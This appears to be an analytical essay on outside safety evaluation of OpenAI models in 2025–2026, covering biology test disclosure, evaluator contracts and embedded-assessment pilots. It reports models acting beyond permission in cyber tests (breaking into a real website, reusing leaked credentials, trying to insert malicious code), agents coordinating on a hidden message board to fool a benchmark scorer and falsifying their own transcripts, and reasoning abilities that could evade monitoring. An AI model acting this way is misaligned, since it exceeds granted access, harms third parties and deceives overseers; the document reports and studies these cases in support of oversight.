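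This seems a reasonable use of outsiders' time, and publishing the reasons for a refusal is good practice. But reviewers who work from the developer's records can more easily notice a missing test or a faulty inference than discover that a more skilful attempt would have produced a more dangerous model.

### How much the biology reports disclose

Readers of a system card face a similar difficulty, with much less information. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist of the information readers need to judge a chemical or biological test.

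At least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but any single test usually met far fewer. OpenAI's test of o3 on published lab protocols met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and its set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. No Google DeepMind test met more than 5 of 19. None of the three companies printed an example question, fully described how it drew out the model's best performance, or stated what results would have changed its conclusion.

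OpenAI gave o3 an easier version of SecureBio's virology test, with a single correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio later used its recommended format, in which the model must find every correct statement, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement the easier version had hidden. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used but not how that format might affect the result. It could hardly have compared the two formats in the card, because SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

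OpenAI's reporting has since improved. In the Astra card, it uses SecureBio's preferred format, gives a threshold for every biology test, shows scores with and without the adjustment for refusals, and explains why it is retiring two older tests. One of those two had a flaw that let some versions of the model infer how many correct answers to look for. OpenAI still describes only in general terms how it tried to get the model's best performance on the High tests. It also doesn't say how many of those tests a model would have to fail before OpenAI stopped treating it as High.

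### The incidents of July 2026

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had twice acted on the real internet during outside cyber tests. Both cases were separate from the incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Irregular meant to run its test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The fictional target of one challenge happened to share its name with a real website, so a model broke into that site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. It then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular reported the incident to OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular also paused the evaluations, notified the affected parties and added safeguards. As of OpenAI's disclosure, it had found no effects beyond the site's own data.

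AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models and lists 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. It reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public and registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server in its test environment to the internet, but the server setup didn't work. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

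AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained the incident within about an hour. The team relied on general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring of the test itself. AISI acknowledged that it hadn't told the agents how they could use the internet, and that a faulty prompt had led some of them to believe the task was impossible within the rules. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

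AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access, and said it would add live monitoring and ask METR for an independent review. OpenAI promised that within weeks it would review its approach to third-party testing, including how it approves internet access and lowered safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, and when a test must stop. A month later, in the Astra card, OpenAI described tighter controls on its own training and evaluations but reported no outcome from this review. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

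The incidents also prompted AISI to test Astra in simulations of very hard cyber challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether Astra could use the internet, it took out-of-scope actions, such as attacks on open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it took such actions in 2 of 500. AISI later reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

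OpenAI's own test of a similar temptation had the opposite result. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked planted, off-limits services in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. The results may differ only because the tests offered different shortcuts, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have been too confident in Astra. AISI's result is also uncertain, because Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated and AISI couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

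AISI also examined how easily a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning. Without writing any reasoning down, Astra could solve maths problems with a time horizon of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It followed instructions about what its chain of thought should look like in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring, but it didn't test whether Astra does so. AISI couldn't finish its tests of Astra as an agent, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries, which it intends to use to monitor its cyber evaluations, were missing on long simulated cyber runs.

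## Confidentiality, payment, publication rights and work inside OpenAI

Private evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements before OpenAI shows them anything confidential. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test models before release, so outsiders can compare the company's account of its rights with the contract wording.

By its own account, OpenAI reviews and approves evaluators' publications to protect confidential information and to get the facts right. It points to reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular that came out after such a review. The contract wording allows much more than this:

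- The evaluator must keep secret whatever it learns about OpenAI's business, technology and research while doing the work. Its own results count as confidential too, and so do the terms of the contract.
- If OpenAI has not released a model by the planned publication date, everything the model produced is confidential, along with any work the evaluator did using it.
- The evaluator may use its results for non-commercial research and academic publication, but it must first submit the text to OpenAI and get written approval.

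The excerpts don't limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing approval, so under their wording it could refuse just because a result was embarrassing. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so other clauses might set limits.

The clause on unreleased models also covers versions and snapshots, so releasing the public model does not lift the restriction on results from an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version. These versions often reveal the most about what a model can do. Under one excerpt, protection for ordinary confidential information ends after two years, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets.

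### How METR describes its independence

METR worked on its GPT-5.6 Sol report under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR describes an informal understanding that the team would look for confidential material but not vet conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public.

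METR also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. That might have included METR's judgement that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the judgement relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR still supports the arrangement. It thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence, and that it is reasonable for them to check a report for accidental leaks. It also wants to try ways of running outside evaluations without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship. This is a good argument for a trial period, but it gets weaker as the trial goes on, and METR's team has been testing OpenAI's models since 2023.

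### Payment and partnership

OpenAI offers all its third-party evaluators compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models, or both. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results and that some evaluators turn it down. METR, for example, takes no money for such assessments as a matter of policy, but it accepts free model use. It estimates that it used about $400,000 of credits in a single investigation in the summer of 2026.

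Credits pay for experiments, not salaries, so they probably give METR less reason to please OpenAI than a fee would. But an evaluator that takes no money still needs OpenAI to grant it access again, and I suspect few evaluators could replace that access elsewhere.

Apollo's tie to OpenAI is different because Apollo is also its research partner. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists joint work that includes stress-testing OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming. Apollo is therefore assessing a training process that it has helped OpenAI to study. The partnership has produced unflattering results, though. One joint project found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on, models could increasingly favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user had asked.

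### From testing models to investigating the company

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the most serious risks. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger then depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to bad behaviour, as well as on the model itself. Testing the final checkpoint can't show whether monitoring was running during that earlier use.

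METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 was an early attempt to study the companies themselves. It examined whether AI systems could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies, where they would run without the company's permission or control. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta collaborated closely on the research. For one part of the project, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining himself as an evil version of its model Claude and looking for a way to launch such a deployment without getting caught. The risk questionnaire that METR later used for Sol came from the same project.

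In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a run of ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a known software vulnerability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR investigated after the attack, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how to fool the benchmark's scorer.

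Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They took no payment. OpenAI set the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The investigators could not assess:

- the agents' use of similar message boards in training since May
- their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
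- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes worked

The end date was sensible because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. But the limited scope meant that the report explains the agents' conduct much better than it explains OpenAI's. Readers who want to know whether the company should have noticed sooner have to rely on OpenAI's own account, which METR did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

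#### How the investigators got better data

The original plan was for two days on site. After the first visit, METR proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with the data it had already supplied because collecting the rest would take much longer. METR agreed, on the condition that it could describe the gaps clearly.

That condition mattered when METR warned in its second draft that its roughly 285 transcripts probably contained only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, estimated the share at about 30%, and invited the investigators back to work with a much larger set. METR estimates that the final set of about 1,300 transcripts captured a little over 90% of activity on the message board. The team learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as though they had run a different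 command. METR would have missed this if it had published after the second visit.

As METR says, OpenAI deserves some credit for cooperating. It let the investigators question nine researchers in some depth and gave them unredacted transcripts. But they could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the unreleased model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had deactivated and restricted that model.

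#### What limits the findings

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the agents made errors that it took a while to catch, and that others probably remain. Other copies of Sol were among the models that had used the message board, so it is uncomfortable to depend on Sol this much to analyse the incident, though METR's human spot checks help.

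OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the high-level scope and terms of the work. METR's private report had more than 100 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

METR wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and it acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It also revised the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and I see no particular reason to doubt them. But if the report seems gentle towards OpenAI, METR's incentives and OpenAI's feedback are a plausible explanation.

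METR and Redwood staff also spent three weeks that summer stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported several new vulnerabilities.

### The September pledge

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had just made a similar pledge, and details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many people in the field.

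The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded quickly with conditions in a letter published on 18 September, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The forum asked for the same access to systems, data, tools and spaces that an internal assessor would have, as well as access to the company's board, freedom to publish and protection from retaliation. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

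Three days later, GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper recommended continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating concerns. It also recommended that assessors cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

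OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as built around safety cases, which are structured arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. OpenAI wanted outsiders to check whether the evidence in a safety case held up, whether staff had followed the case's conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. An evaluator could hardly answer these questions from outside the company.

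The principles also gave companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. A delay makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify when publication would mainly embarrass the company, as with a finding that staff had ignored the conditions of a safety case.

### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Two of them, Transluce and Goodfire, had previously played little part in OpenAI's published safety testing. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire specialises in analysing what happens inside a model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the scope of the work, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds further details.

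| Evaluator | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records from that run |
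| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |

METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, and it has a preliminary agreement with OpenAI for a second assessment, which would cover monitoring. Goodfire's work is the least like an independent assessment. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

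Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in more detail:

| Term | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
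| Further limit on publication | Nothing learned in staff conversations, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | No results on internal-only models |
| What it may tell readers about the limits | How redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI has declined to confirm something | What access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

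Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

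As written, these terms are clearly better for evaluators than those in the 2025 excerpts, under which the contract terms were confidential and OpenAI's approval had no stated limits. Evaluators can now tell readers what they were refused. Disclosure of this kind preceded OpenAI's release of more data in the Hugging Face investigation. Apollo Research calls its right to explain its conditions and limitations an essential part of the pilot.

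The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness. About nine-tenths of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI supplied on METR's third visit came from an unreleased model. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model that OpenAI used only internally, it could tell the committee but not the public.

### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics say the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because staff can tell assessors what they have missed. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who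 is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI had also dismissed staff before it announced the pilots. In October, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the company's latest firings exposed the risks of that approach. Koch works with AI whistleblowers and so already has a clear view on the question. Even so, employees who have seen colleagues dismissed may become more cautious about what they tell an assessor. An approved list could make conversations safer for the people on it, but it does little for someone with a concern who isn't on it.

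OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for assessing its safety claims.

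These are fair reasons to begin with a pilot, but the pilot is not what Altman promised. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling separate commitments, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He still welcomes the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it and the partners are credible. By then, Anthropic's pledge had led to a public assessment, published by METR on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development.

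The evaluators accepted less access than they wanted. Apollo argued in September that meaningful testing required employee-equivalent access, but seven weeks later it accepted a narrower arrangement. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepted because the pilot still lets it see internal information that outsiders have not generally had, and because it and OpenAI intend to follow up in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access. They have not yet settled the details.
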